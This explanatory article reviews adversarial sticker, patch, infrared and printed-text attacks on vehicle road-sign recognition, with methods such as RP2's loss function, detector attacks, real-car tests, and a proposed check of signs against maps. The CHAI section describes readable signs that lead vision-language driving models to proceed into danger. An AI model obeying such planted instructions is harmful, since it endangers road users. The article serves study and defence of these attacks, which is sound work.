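# Sticker attacks on road-sign recognition and the defence of checking signs against maps and other vehicles

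## How vehicles read road signs and where the map check came from

Traffic sign recognition is software that finds and identifies road signs in camera images. It is common in new cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found that at least thirteen offered a windshield camera that reads signs. In an ordinary car, the software shows the signs to the driver on the instrument cluster, the infotainment screen or a head-up display, according to Menon (2026) in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*. In a self-driving car, its output can determine whether the car stops.

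Printed stickers can make the software miss a sign, detect one that is not there, or mistake one sign for another. Researchers call such a sticker an adversarial patch, meaning a small printed pattern that an attacker has computed to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. One proposed defence leaves the camera software unchanged but has the vehicle check the camera's reading against a record of the signs that should be at its location before acting. Engineers and journalists suggested this within weeks of the first widely reported sticker attack, in the summer of 2017. However, roads change, so a mismatch does not by itself show that anyone has tampered with a sign.

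### One stop sign, from camera to brake

A car drives towards a stop sign at 30 mph. Its camera captures a series of still images, or frames, and in the earliest ones the sign is a small patch of pixels. The production cars that Wang and colleagues tested detected clean signs from about 50 metres away, which this car would cover in under four seconds. The steps described below must all happen within that time, and they repeat for every frame.

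The software does two jobs on each frame, which Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) separate into detection and classification in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Detection finds where a sign is in the image and returns a rectangle around it, known as a bounding box. Classification decides what the sign is by giving the part of the image inside the rectangle a label from a fixed list, with a confidence score. The classifier that Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) built for their stop-sign experiment in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* shrank every sign to only 32 by 32 pixels and chose among 17 labels. None of the labels was for a stop sign with something stuck on it, so the output was always some ordinary sign.

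Many current systems do both jobs with one neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following hand-written rules. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked one such network, YOLO v5. For each candidate rectangle, it outputs a probability that the rectangle contains an object, a correction to the rectangle's position, and a probability for each possible category. YOLO is quick because it does all this in one pass. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then label them, which is slower but tends to be more accurate. An attacker can make YOLO miss a sign by lowering the object probability far enough, or mislabel it by leaving that probability alone and shifting the category probabilities.

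Single frames are unreliable, so a tracker links the rectangles from one frame to the next and treats them as one sign. Ordinary tracking keeps a sign for about three seconds at most after the last detection. Wang and colleagues found that three of their four cars remembered signs for longer. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The car still behaved as if the sign were there. They call this design spatial memorization. The vehicle remembers a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position, so one brief detection is enough to register a sign, whether real or fake.

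When the display shows a sign depends on the type of sign. A stop sign has to appear before the car reaches it. The three cars that could read speed limits showed the new limit only when they were halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the new limit starts there. The display therefore shows the whole system's final output rather than the detector's frame-by-frame results, and this matters to anyone testing a car without access to its software.

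### Driver assistance and driverless operation

In driver assistance, a person remains responsible for the driving. If the software misses a stop sign, the display shows no icon, but a driver who is watching the road stops anyway. That protection weakens once drivers come to rely on the display. It weakens further if the car itself brakes or changes speed in response to signs, because the driver then has to notice a wrong action and undo it in a second or two.

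In driverless operation nobody in the car has that job, so the vehicle needs another way to catch a misread sign. For obstacles, engineers combine several types of sensor. Pavlitska and colleagues hold that this does not work for signs, because sign recognition uses only camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, cannot make up for its errors. That may be slightly too strong, since a lidar could perhaps tell an octagon from a rectangle at close range. But distance measurements would not reveal the number on a speed limit sign, which is ink on a flat plate. A second camera would not help either, because it would record the same sticker. The vehicle can instead check its reading against a map or reports from vehicles that drove past before the sticker went up.

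### Hiding, appearing and misclassification attacks

A hiding attack prevents a car from detecting a real sign. If it hides a stop sign, the car may enter the junction without slowing and hit crossing traffic. Hiding a speed limit sign can also endanger people. Wang and colleagues chose the 25 mph sign for their tests partly because it usually stands in residential or school districts, where children may be crossing the street.

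An appearing attack, which some researchers call an "appearance attack", makes the software detect a sign that is not there. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that detects a false 5 km/h limit on a highway, brakes hard and is hit from behind. The attacker does not need to touch a real sign, because the pattern can go on a billboard, the back of a van or a pedestrian's T-shirt. Ma and colleagues designed their patterns to pass for logos or graffiti. A pattern on a van also moves with the traffic, so a road authority would not find it by inspecting its signs.

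A misclassification attack makes the software read one sign as another. In the 2017 experiment, the software read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and a car that trusted this reading would carry on through the junction. Jia and colleagues distinguish an attacker who accepts any wrong label from one who wants a particular label. This matters for a location check because a random wrong label will often look out of place on the road, while an attacker who can choose the label can choose one that fits.

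### What the attacker knows about the model

An attacker with white-box access has the model's structure, training data and weights, which are the numbers set during training. The attacker can then calculate how changing any pixel would shift the output, and adjust the sticker accordingly. An attacker with black-box access has none of this, but can sometimes submit images and observe the labels the model returns. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an early attack on sign classifiers that worked this way. The attackers used the labels to train a substitute model, computed a pattern to fool the substitute, and found that the pattern also worked on the original.

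That last step is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the attack on a model they have and uses it on a system whose model they cannot see. It needs no queries if the attacker can find a public model that resembles the hidden one closely enough. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat to production cars, because manufacturers keep their models closed and nobody has a general method for reverse-engineering them.

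In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues assumed white-box access because an attacker who can probe a system can usually build a similar model from the feedback. They also argued that a designer should plan for the strongest attacker, following Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) mistakenly described white-box access as being able to show the classifier signs and see its output, as a car's owner could. That is black-box access, which makes the attacker's job much harder.

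Experiments disagree on how much harder a secret model makes an attack. Most of the transferred patterns that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars failed, while Ma and colleagues succeeded in nearly all their trials on two commercial systems. Secrecy therefore gives some protection, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it.

### The 2017 experiment and the first proposals for a location check

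Evtimov and colleagues made all this public with a small experiment. They put printed stickers on a real stop sign, photographed it from a range of distances and angles, and found that their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They released the paper in July 2017. By 4 August, Autoblog (2017) had reported that researchers had worked out how to hack self-driving cars. Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) brought the story to computer-security readers the same month, and the general business press followed. The Science Museum Group now holds a stickered stop sign from the project, made in 2018 and catalogued as *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples*.

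The team did not test the attack on a self-driving car. They trained their own classifier on about 4,600 sign images, gave it photographs already cropped to the sign, and left attacks on detectors to later work. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, was one of the few journalists to report this, and quoted the team's FAQ as saying that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars."

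The first coverage of sticker attacks included the idea of checking a sign against the car's location. Tarek El-Gaaly, a senior research scientist at the self-driving start-up Voyage, told Car and Driver that context was one fix. According to Autoblog's account of his remarks, a car could use its location to tell that it had misidentified a sign, and it should know not to drive at highway speed in an urban area. El-Gaaly also suggested using several cameras and lidar as failsafes.

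Other outlets credited the researchers with the idea of checking a sign against its location. Edelstein, in *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs*, attributes to them the point that a 65 mph sign does not belong on a city street, and IBTimes UK's *Tricksters can alter street signs to confuse self-driving cars* makes a similar attribution. The paper proposes no location check. Edelstein was working from the Car and Driver article, so El-Gaaly's remarks were probably misattributed to the researchers, although the researchers may have said something similar outside the paper.

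These early suggestions mix two different checks. El-Gaaly's example needs only the type of road, since highway speeds are implausible in a city. IEEE Spectrum proposed the more specific check of coupling the visual classifier with the GPS locations of signs. The difference matters for the 2017 attack, which made a stop sign read as a 45 mph limit. That limit can be normal on a suburban main road, so a check on road type would accept the false reading and the vehicle would miss the stop sign. A list of individual signs would include the stop sign at that spot and expose the error.

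Objections came just as quickly. The discussion under Slashdot's *You Can Trick Self-Driving Cars By Defacing Street Signs* began with the claim that a stop sign does not belong on an interstate highway. Readers replied that road workers hold up stop signs in construction zones, and that short entry ramps to a 50 mph parkway in New York have stop signs. One asked how fast an update could reach every car once a crew had put up a sign. Another said that local authorities know where most of their signs are, but that each negotiates separately over payment for the data and none has a legal duty to keep it accurate. A third said the car would have "two masters", and asked whether it should obey the sign, obey the database, or stop and hand back control. These readers had found the real difficulties, although their anonymous comments are not evidence of how any vehicle works.

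### What a sign database holds

A sign database is a digital record of which signs or traffic rules apply at which locations. To be useful for checking a stop sign, an entry must give at least the sign's type, its position and the direction of traffic it faces. An entry for a speed limit also needs the limit's value and the stretch of road it governs. Authorities, volunteers and vehicles that share what they detect can all help keep the record current. The cross-check compares the camera's reading with this record, or with other vehicles' reports, before the vehicle acts.

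Each kind of attack produces its own kind of mismatch, and each mismatch also has an innocent explanation.

| Camera reading | Database entry | Attack that would explain it | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sign | Stop sign | Hiding | The authority has removed the sign, or a parked truck blocks the view |
| Stop sign | No sign | Appearing | Workers have put up a new or temporary sign |
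| 45 mph limit | 25 mph limit | Misclassification | The authority has raised the limit |

The database will often lack temporary signs, which are valid but put up for a limited time, for example at roadworks. If a sign is removed or a limit changes, the database may be left with a stale entry that no longer matches the road. The vehicle may also have looked up the wrong place because its satellite positioning has drifted or someone is feeding it false signals.

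When the camera and the database disagree, the vehicle may be unable to tell whether the cause is a sticker attack or something innocent. If it always follows the database, stickers will not affect it, but it will drive past a road worker holding a stop sign. It will stop for the worker if it always follows the camera, but then the database gives no protection against stickers.

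## How stickers make a recognition model misread a sign

A sticker changes a classifier's reading of a stop sign if it makes another label score higher than "stop". It can do this without covering the word STOP, and the sign can still look like an ordinary stop sign to a driver.

### Why a small area can be enough

In a much simplified model, repainting a pixel raises or lowers the gap between two labels' scores by a small amount. Suppose "stop" leads by 5 and a sticker covers 100 pixels, each of which can change the gap by 0.1. With ordinary graffiti of the same size, some pixels raise the gap and others lower it, so most of the effect cancels out and the gap typically changes by about 1. An attacker who knows the model's weights can choose every pixel to lower the gap, which reduces it by 10 and flips the label. In a real network the pixels' effects don't simply add up, so the attacker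 adjusts the pixels in small steps, recalculating the direction for each pixel after every step.

Road signs make this easier because many look alike. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign have the same shape, the same red ring and the same zero. As *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) points out, the class depends on a small symbol at the centre, such as the digits of a speed limit or the pictogram on a warning sign. A classifier therefore has to rely heavily on a few pixels.

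### The RP2 optimisation

The stickers in the 2017 stop-sign experiment came from a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a revised version of the paper that set off the press coverage, give the full method. Earlier attacks changed a digital image by tiny amounts all over, background included. That does not carry over to a street. A camera may not pick up such faint changes, nobody can repaint the background, and the sign looks different from every distance and angle. RP2 looks for one pattern, δ, that gets around these problems by making the following sum as small as possible:

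λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| δ | The change to each pixel, which the attacker is solving for |
| M | The mask, a grid with ones where the pattern may go and zeros elsewhere |
| M·δ | The part of the pattern that falls inside the mask |
| ‖ ‖ₚ | The overall size of the change (for p = 1, the sum of the absolute changes) |
| λ | A weight that the attacker sets; a higher value gives a fainter pattern |
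| NPS | The non-printability score, explained below |
| xᵢ | One image of the sign out of a varied set |
| Tᵢ | A transformation that turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in image i |
| f | The classifier, with its weights fixed |
| y* | The label the attacker wants, such as "45 mph limit" |
| J | The loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from y* |

Lowering the loss J makes the classifier more likely to read the sign as the target label y*. Attacks on classifiers typically use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y*. If y* is "45 mph limit", the loss is 4.6 when the classifier gives that label a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when it gives 90%. RP2 reduces the loss with almost the same calculation used to train a network, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights.

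The mask keeps the pattern on the surface of the sign and sets the pattern's outline. The researchers chose outlines that resemble graffiti because people are used to seeing graffiti on signs and ignore it.

The pattern works on a road because the optimisation averages its loss over many images. These include real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and the researchers added artificial changes in cropping and brightness. A pattern that works from 10 feet but fails from 30 has a high average loss, so the optimisation moves away from it. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that defenders should not count on the natural variation of the physical world to break an attack.

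The printability term penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. It is defined as NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p′|, where p̂ runs over the colours in the pattern and p′ over the colours the printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero. The formula then adds up the products, so a pattern made entirely of printable colours scores zero.

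### Laboratory and drive-by results

The team tested RP2 on two classifiers of their own. They trained LISA-CNN on LISA, a collection of US sign images, and it classified 91% of the test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a widely used set of sign photographs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones. Its accuracy was 95.7%.

The stationary tests used photographs of each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The drive-by tests used smartphone video from a car that approached the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. An image counted towards the success rate only if the classifier read a clean sign correctly from the same position, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes weren't counted as successful attacks.

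| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs read as the target label | Drive-by frames read as the target label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster covering the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

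The target label was a 45 mph limit for LISA-CNN and a limit of 80 for GTSRB-CNN. The team also attacked a right-turn warning sign with a poster. LISA-CNN classified the sign as a stop sign in 11 of 15 photographs and misclassified it as something else in the other four.

These percentages come from few images. The 80% in the table is 12 photographs out of 15. In some images, the target label won only narrowly. From 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the stickered sign a confidence of 0.37 for "45 mph limit" and 0.31 for "stop". The researchers also cropped every image by hand to match the clean images they had given RP2. When they later used partly random crops, the share of images read as the target label averaged 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, but the share with any wrong label was 90% and 100% respectively. The second pair of figures is more worrying for a car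 approaching a junction, because any wrong label means the car has missed the stop sign.

RP2 still works against common classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers put RP2 patches covering about 19% of the surface on a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four standard classifiers with no special defence read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. The researchers had computed the patches on other models, so this was a transfer attack. But the farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres, which is very late for a car to read a speed limit.

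### The dispute over detectors

A car has to find a sign before it can identify it, because it does not receive photographs already cropped to the sign. This was the basis of the main technical objection to the 2017 experiment.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own photographs and videos. Both found every stickered stop sign in the photographs. In the videos, they detected the stickered signs about as well as real ones. The same group had already argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that such attacks posed little threat to detectors. In that study, the group's own patterns had little effect on a stop-sign detector in outdoor video.

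Lu and colleagues thought that the close cropping explained much of RP2's success. A sign cropped tightly and resized to 32 by 32 pixels looks much the same from 10 feet as from 40, so the pattern has to work under less variation. A detector draws its own box imprecisely, so the pattern lands in a different part of the box each time. The detector also works with more pixels, at least 64 by 64 for each prediction in the YOLO version they describe, and can use what surrounds the sign.

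These are good reasons to expect a detector to be harder to fool. But RP2 had computed its stickers to fool classifiers, so the experiment showed only that those stickers did not transfer to detectors. It did not test patterns computed directly against a detector. Lu and colleagues said they were not claiming that detectors were immune, only that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled one.

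That changed within two months. In December 2017, Lu's own group described the examples in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) as the first to do so. The same month, the RP2 team reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that they had fooled YOLO with stickers.

The RP2 team's full reply came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They attacked YOLO v2, which divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell. That makes 1,805 boxes, and any one of them can give the sign away. The team therefore replaced the classifier loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

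J_d = max over s and b of P(s, b, y, f(x))

Here x is the scene with the altered sign, f(x) is the detector's full output, and y is the label "stop sign". P is the probability of y for box b in grid cell s. In this hiding attack, the attacker lowers the maximum of P over all boxes and cells until it falls below the detector's threshold for reporting an object, which is 25% by default in YOLO v2. The team also moved and resized the sign within the scene during the optimisation, which dealt with the objection about shifting boxes.

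In the laboratory, YOLO v2 failed to recognise the stop sign in about 85% of video frames, whether the sign was covered with a poster or had stickers on it. Outdoors, it failed in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The poster also worked against Faster R-CNN, which the team had not used to compute it, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. Lu's group had been wrong to doubt that such patterns existed, but partly right about why they would be difficult to make. The attacks succeeded less often outdoors, where conditions varied more, and much less often when the model was also different.

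The range was also short, with the 2018 team reporting success up to 30 feet from the sign. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in about 0.7 seconds. If the car had recognised the sign earlier in its approach, it might already be braking by then, and a car with spatial memorization would also have the sign stored.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) directly attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that labels many candidate boxes of different sizes. The pattern has to cause a wrong label in all of them. They also averaged over varied viewing conditions, and produced stop signs that Faster R-CNN consistently misidentified as other objects.

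A recent trial suggests that such an attack can work from farther away. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern made using the ShapeShifter method and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres. The sign fooled the vehicle's detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model on the vehicle, which outlines each object pixel by pixel, still found the sign at both distances. The researchers had computed the pattern only against the detector, so the trial did not test the second model against an attacker who targeted both.

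The RP2 team had adapted its method to object detectors more than a year before the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), which still reported that the RP2 signs were "currently not dangerous to object detection models". The review was correct about the 2017 signs, but a defender who relied on that sentence could easily have missed the later attack.

### Edge patches, generated images and naturalistic patches

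The early patterns were easy to see, and many worked well only on the model the attacker had used to compute them. Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to fix one or both problems, with mixed success.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confine the pattern to a thin ring along the sign's edge, leaving the symbol uncovered. On average the ring takes up less than a tenth of the image. A neural network generates the pattern and is penalised during training for colours and textures that stand out from the sign's own. Like RP2, the method averages over random changes in angle, size and brightness.

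With full access to each model, the attack's best success rates on digital images were between 80% and 92% for four classifiers. Ji and colleagues then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Patterns computed for one classifier fooled it in 78.3% of these photographs and fooled the other three in 43% to 52%. The team cropped the photographs before classification and did not test a detector, so the 2017 objection applies here almost unchanged. The success rate also fell as the camera moved back, perhaps partly because the prints were small.

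Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who inspects signs, because a classifier can misread a speed limit sign whose number is complete and legible. It is less clear how noticeable the ring would be on a real road, because the team measured this with image-similarity scores and did not ask people.

Ma and colleagues made their logo-like patterns with a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written description. Their method, DiffSign, steers the model until a detector recognises a sign in the picture. One part of the loss function rewards detection as the chosen sign. Another penalises resemblance to the real sign, because a poster with the word STOP on it would just be a fake stop sign. Without the detection part, the success rate for stop signs in simulation fell from over 80% to 0.9%, so the model rarely produces such pictures by chance.

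DiffSign's main advance is that its patterns also fool detectors they were not computed on. In the same kind of simulation, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels fooled its target detector 98.6% of the time, but no other detector more than 20.4% of the time. DiffSign patterns computed on YOLO v5 fooled seven other detectors at rates between 42% and 100%. A likely reason is that the older attack exploits quirks of one network, while DiffSign's generated pictures contain broad shapes and colours that many networks have learned to associate with signs.

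Outdoors, at distances up to 30 metres, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The stop-sign version succeeded much less often at night (47.8%) than in sunshine (85.4%). Ma and colleagues also showed pictures to 121 people. Only 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, which means it does not work as an ordinary forgery. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so most people would find it a bit odd.

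In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results with a related idea. They also used an image generator to make natural-looking patches meant to hide a stop sign from the detector, starting from categories such as "peacock" and "bear". They stuck the patches on a sign in front of a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle running a version of YOLO v5. The car and the sign both stayed still.

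At 0.30 metres, the detector's average confidence in the clean sign was 0.78, and the large patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. At that distance, a large patch filled about 14% of the camera image, far more than a sticker on a roadside sign would during most of a car's approach. At 0.90 metres, the same patches lowered confidence by less than 0.02. Even the biggest drop left average confidence at about 0.42, so with a reporting threshold of 0.25, as in YOLO v2, the detector would probably still have reported the sign most of the time.

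D'Urso and colleagues also repeated the measurements with plain white and plain black squares, a control that every test of this kind should have. At 0.30 metres, the large squares lowered confidence by 0.27 and 0.23, so much of the patches' effect came from covering part of the sign. At 0.60 metres, the large black square lowered confidence more than any of the three computed patches did.

The contrast with DiffSign is smaller than it looks, because the two teams attempted different tasks. In an appearing attack, the attacker controls the whole picture. A patch that hides a stop sign has to outweigh the red octagon still visible around it, which is probably harder.

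### Fluorescent ink and infrared light

An attacker can also draw the pattern in fluorescent ink instead of using a visible sticker. Some of these inks are almost colourless in ordinary light and glow under an ultraviolet lamp, so the pattern appears only while the lamp is on.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used infrared light instead. They placed a spinning blade with infrared LEDs in front of a sign. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a bright shape over the sign. At distances from 5 to 20 metres, one classifier misread a stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames, and another did so in 41% to 100%, depending on the distance and the shape. With the LEDs off and the blade still turning, both classifiers read the sign correctly.

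The attack does not work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposure is then too short to capture a full turn of the blade. It also requires a camera without an infrared filter, and a manufacturer can check whether the filter is missing and add one.

### Readable signs and vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems show their camera images to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text, and ask it what the car should do. Such a model can read any words in view, including words unrelated to official road signs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that the model may also act on those words.

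A CHAI sign carries a short, readable instruction rather than a pattern computed to confuse a detector, and the attack works because the model treats the words as guidance. The attacker still uses a computer search to find wording and colours that work across many images of a scene. In one example, a sign reading "Proceed" failed to make the model drive on while pedestrians were crossing, but the same word in different colours succeeded.

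Burbano and colleagues tested driving with DriveLM, a system in which a model answers a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. They tested the signs on street scenes that they had not used in the search. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the system chose the attacker's action in 81.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, a model with openly available weights, the figures were 51.3% and 33.1%. The InternVL result is much less impressive because the model often picked the dangerous action without a sign and the results varied a lot between runs.

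The team also printed signs for a small robot car with another vehicle in its way, so the right answer was to stop. GPT-4o's output was to go ahead in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5% when it was off to the side, compared with 4.3% with no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4%. One of GPT-4o's written explanations included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In a separate test with a real stop sign in view, GPT-4o followed the CHAI sign and recommended a left turn. Both models are well behind current models, so the rates may be different today.

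Conventional patches did poorly against vision-language models. In a drone-landing task with a third model, LLaVA, a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time. A manufacturer that switches to a vision-language model might therefore become less vulnerable to computed patterns and more vulnerable to plain text, although one test on a drone is thin evidence that computed patterns would be less effective.

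Filtering out all text would block a CHAI sign, but it would also prevent the car from reading a road worker's sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation. A sign database may not help much, because a model that outputs "proceed" directly from the camera images never identifies a sign that the car could look up.

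## Testing whether a sticker fools a real vehicle

Researchers usually test a sticker on a model they run themselves, where they can read the label and confidence for every frame. In a production car, the camera module is closed, and often the only output they can see is an icon on the display. They therefore have to test the whole system at once, from the printed sign to the icon, and decide beforehand what counts as a success. Teams have defined success differently, which is one reason their success rates vary so much.

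### Demonstrations on single vehicles

The first team known to have fooled a production car with computed patterns worked at HARMAN, a car-electronics company. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes speed limit signs with a pattern across the whole face. The team restricted the pattern to shades of grey so that it would look like wear or sun damage.

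The researchers computed the patterns on their own classifiers and expected fewer than 5% to work on the car. To avoid printing hundreds of full-size signs, they showed about 1,500 candidate patterns on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. They then ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to compute the patterns. About 100 candidates fooled it from more than 90% of the viewpoints, and the researchers picked by hand which of these to print.

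The researchers set up the altered signs among clean ones on a test track in the Negev desert. They drove an unnamed production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded its readings from its internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The recognition system sometimes froze for about a minute, which the team counted as a successful attack. They counted an attack as a failure if the car did not react to the sign at all, because they considered ignoring an altered sign a valid way to deal with such an attack. In a test of an attack meant to hide signs, the same outcome would be a success.

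The 40% rate applies only to patterns that had passed a demanding selection, and the rate for unselected patterns would probably be much lower. But an attacker can select patterns the same way and needs only one that works. If each printed sign has an independent 40% chance of fooling the car, an attacker who prints three has a 78% chance that at least one will work.

The best-known demonstration appears in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee's account of 18 months of work. Its researchers computed stickers that fooled their own webcam-based classifier, put them on a 35 mph sign, and tried the sign on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. The stickers made the camera read the limit as 85 mph. The researchers eventually used a piece of tape instead of the computed stickers.

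The team then removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop. The display still showed 85 when they were down to a single strip of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. This was effectively a control experiment, and it showed that the computed pattern was unnecessary. The original stickers may have worked only because they changed the shape of the digit. McAfee's result is therefore good evidence that a small mark can change a reading, but weak evidence that computed patterns transfer to production cars.

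In these Teslas, the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the speed limit the car recognised. When the driver did this after the car misread the taped sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The effect seemed to occur only with the first version of this cruise control. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee describes its testing of that camera as very limited. The older Teslas remained on the road, and their owners could not upgrade the hardware.

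A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign would fool a person too, and that the company did not consider the trick an attack. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. This does not show that they misread the sign, because someone who misses the tape could still read the number correctly or incorrectly, and McAfee does not report a test with drivers.

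Mobileye, which supplied the camera, also said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports that the company expected "crowd sourced mapping" and other data to back up the camera. Even a crude check against the car's location would catch the taped sign, because hardly any American road has an 85 mph limit. It would be less useful against a sign that read 45 instead of 35.

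Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, fooled a different Mobileye product without computing any pattern. The Mobileye 630 PRO is a separate camera and display that warns the driver but does not control the car. The researchers first projected signs onto a screen and onto the leaves of a tree, and the device accepted them all, including signs in colours that no real traffic sign uses.

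They then changed a 35 to a 30 among the winning numbers in a lottery advertisement, because the device recognised 30 km/h limits but not 35. They stuck the printed advertisement to the back of a car and followed it around a closed car park. The device displayed a 30 km/h limit. It also displayed a limit of 50, a number from the original advertisement, which shows that a system this permissive can report false signs without any attacker. Nassi and colleagues give no success rate.

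### Thirty combinations on four production cars

These demonstrations could not show how common the weakness was, because each involved a single supplier's or carmaker's system. Wang and colleagues tested four car models, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that their results can apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold there in 2023. They put the figure for earlier tests, where it was known, at no more than 3.8%.

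The researchers informed the companies, but publicly they only listed five models and said they had tested four of them. Owners therefore cannot look up the results for their own car.

The team tested only hiding attacks, with stickers on real signs. They chose three methods whose patterns had already fooled models other than the ones used to compute them: RP2, from the stop-sign experiments; SIB, which another group published in 2019; and FTE, from Jia and colleagues' 2022 paper. They computed patterns for each method on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which stood in for the cars' unknown software.

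They first checked that they could reproduce the published results on the models used in the original papers. Their versions of the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Errors in reproducing the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and surrogate model, and drove each one three times. They had four cars, two signs (a stop sign and a 25 mph limit), three attack methods and two surrogate models. That would have made 48 combinations, but some of the cars could read only one of the signs. An attack counted as successful unless the car displayed the sign correctly.

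Two combinations succeeded on every run, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. For one of the two combinations that always worked, though, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. Jia and colleagues had reported success against one unnamed production car, but Wang and colleagues found that such success did not carry over to production cars in general.

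The team ran each combination only three times, so it could have missed a few stickers that work intermittently. A sticker that works on half of all approaches has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three runs. There cannot have been many such stickers, because most would have worked in some runs and failed in others, and no combination did. Whether an attack worked seems to have depended much more on the car, the sign and the pattern than on chance. A manufacturer can therefore learn something from a few runs on its own car, but very little from another manufacturer's result.

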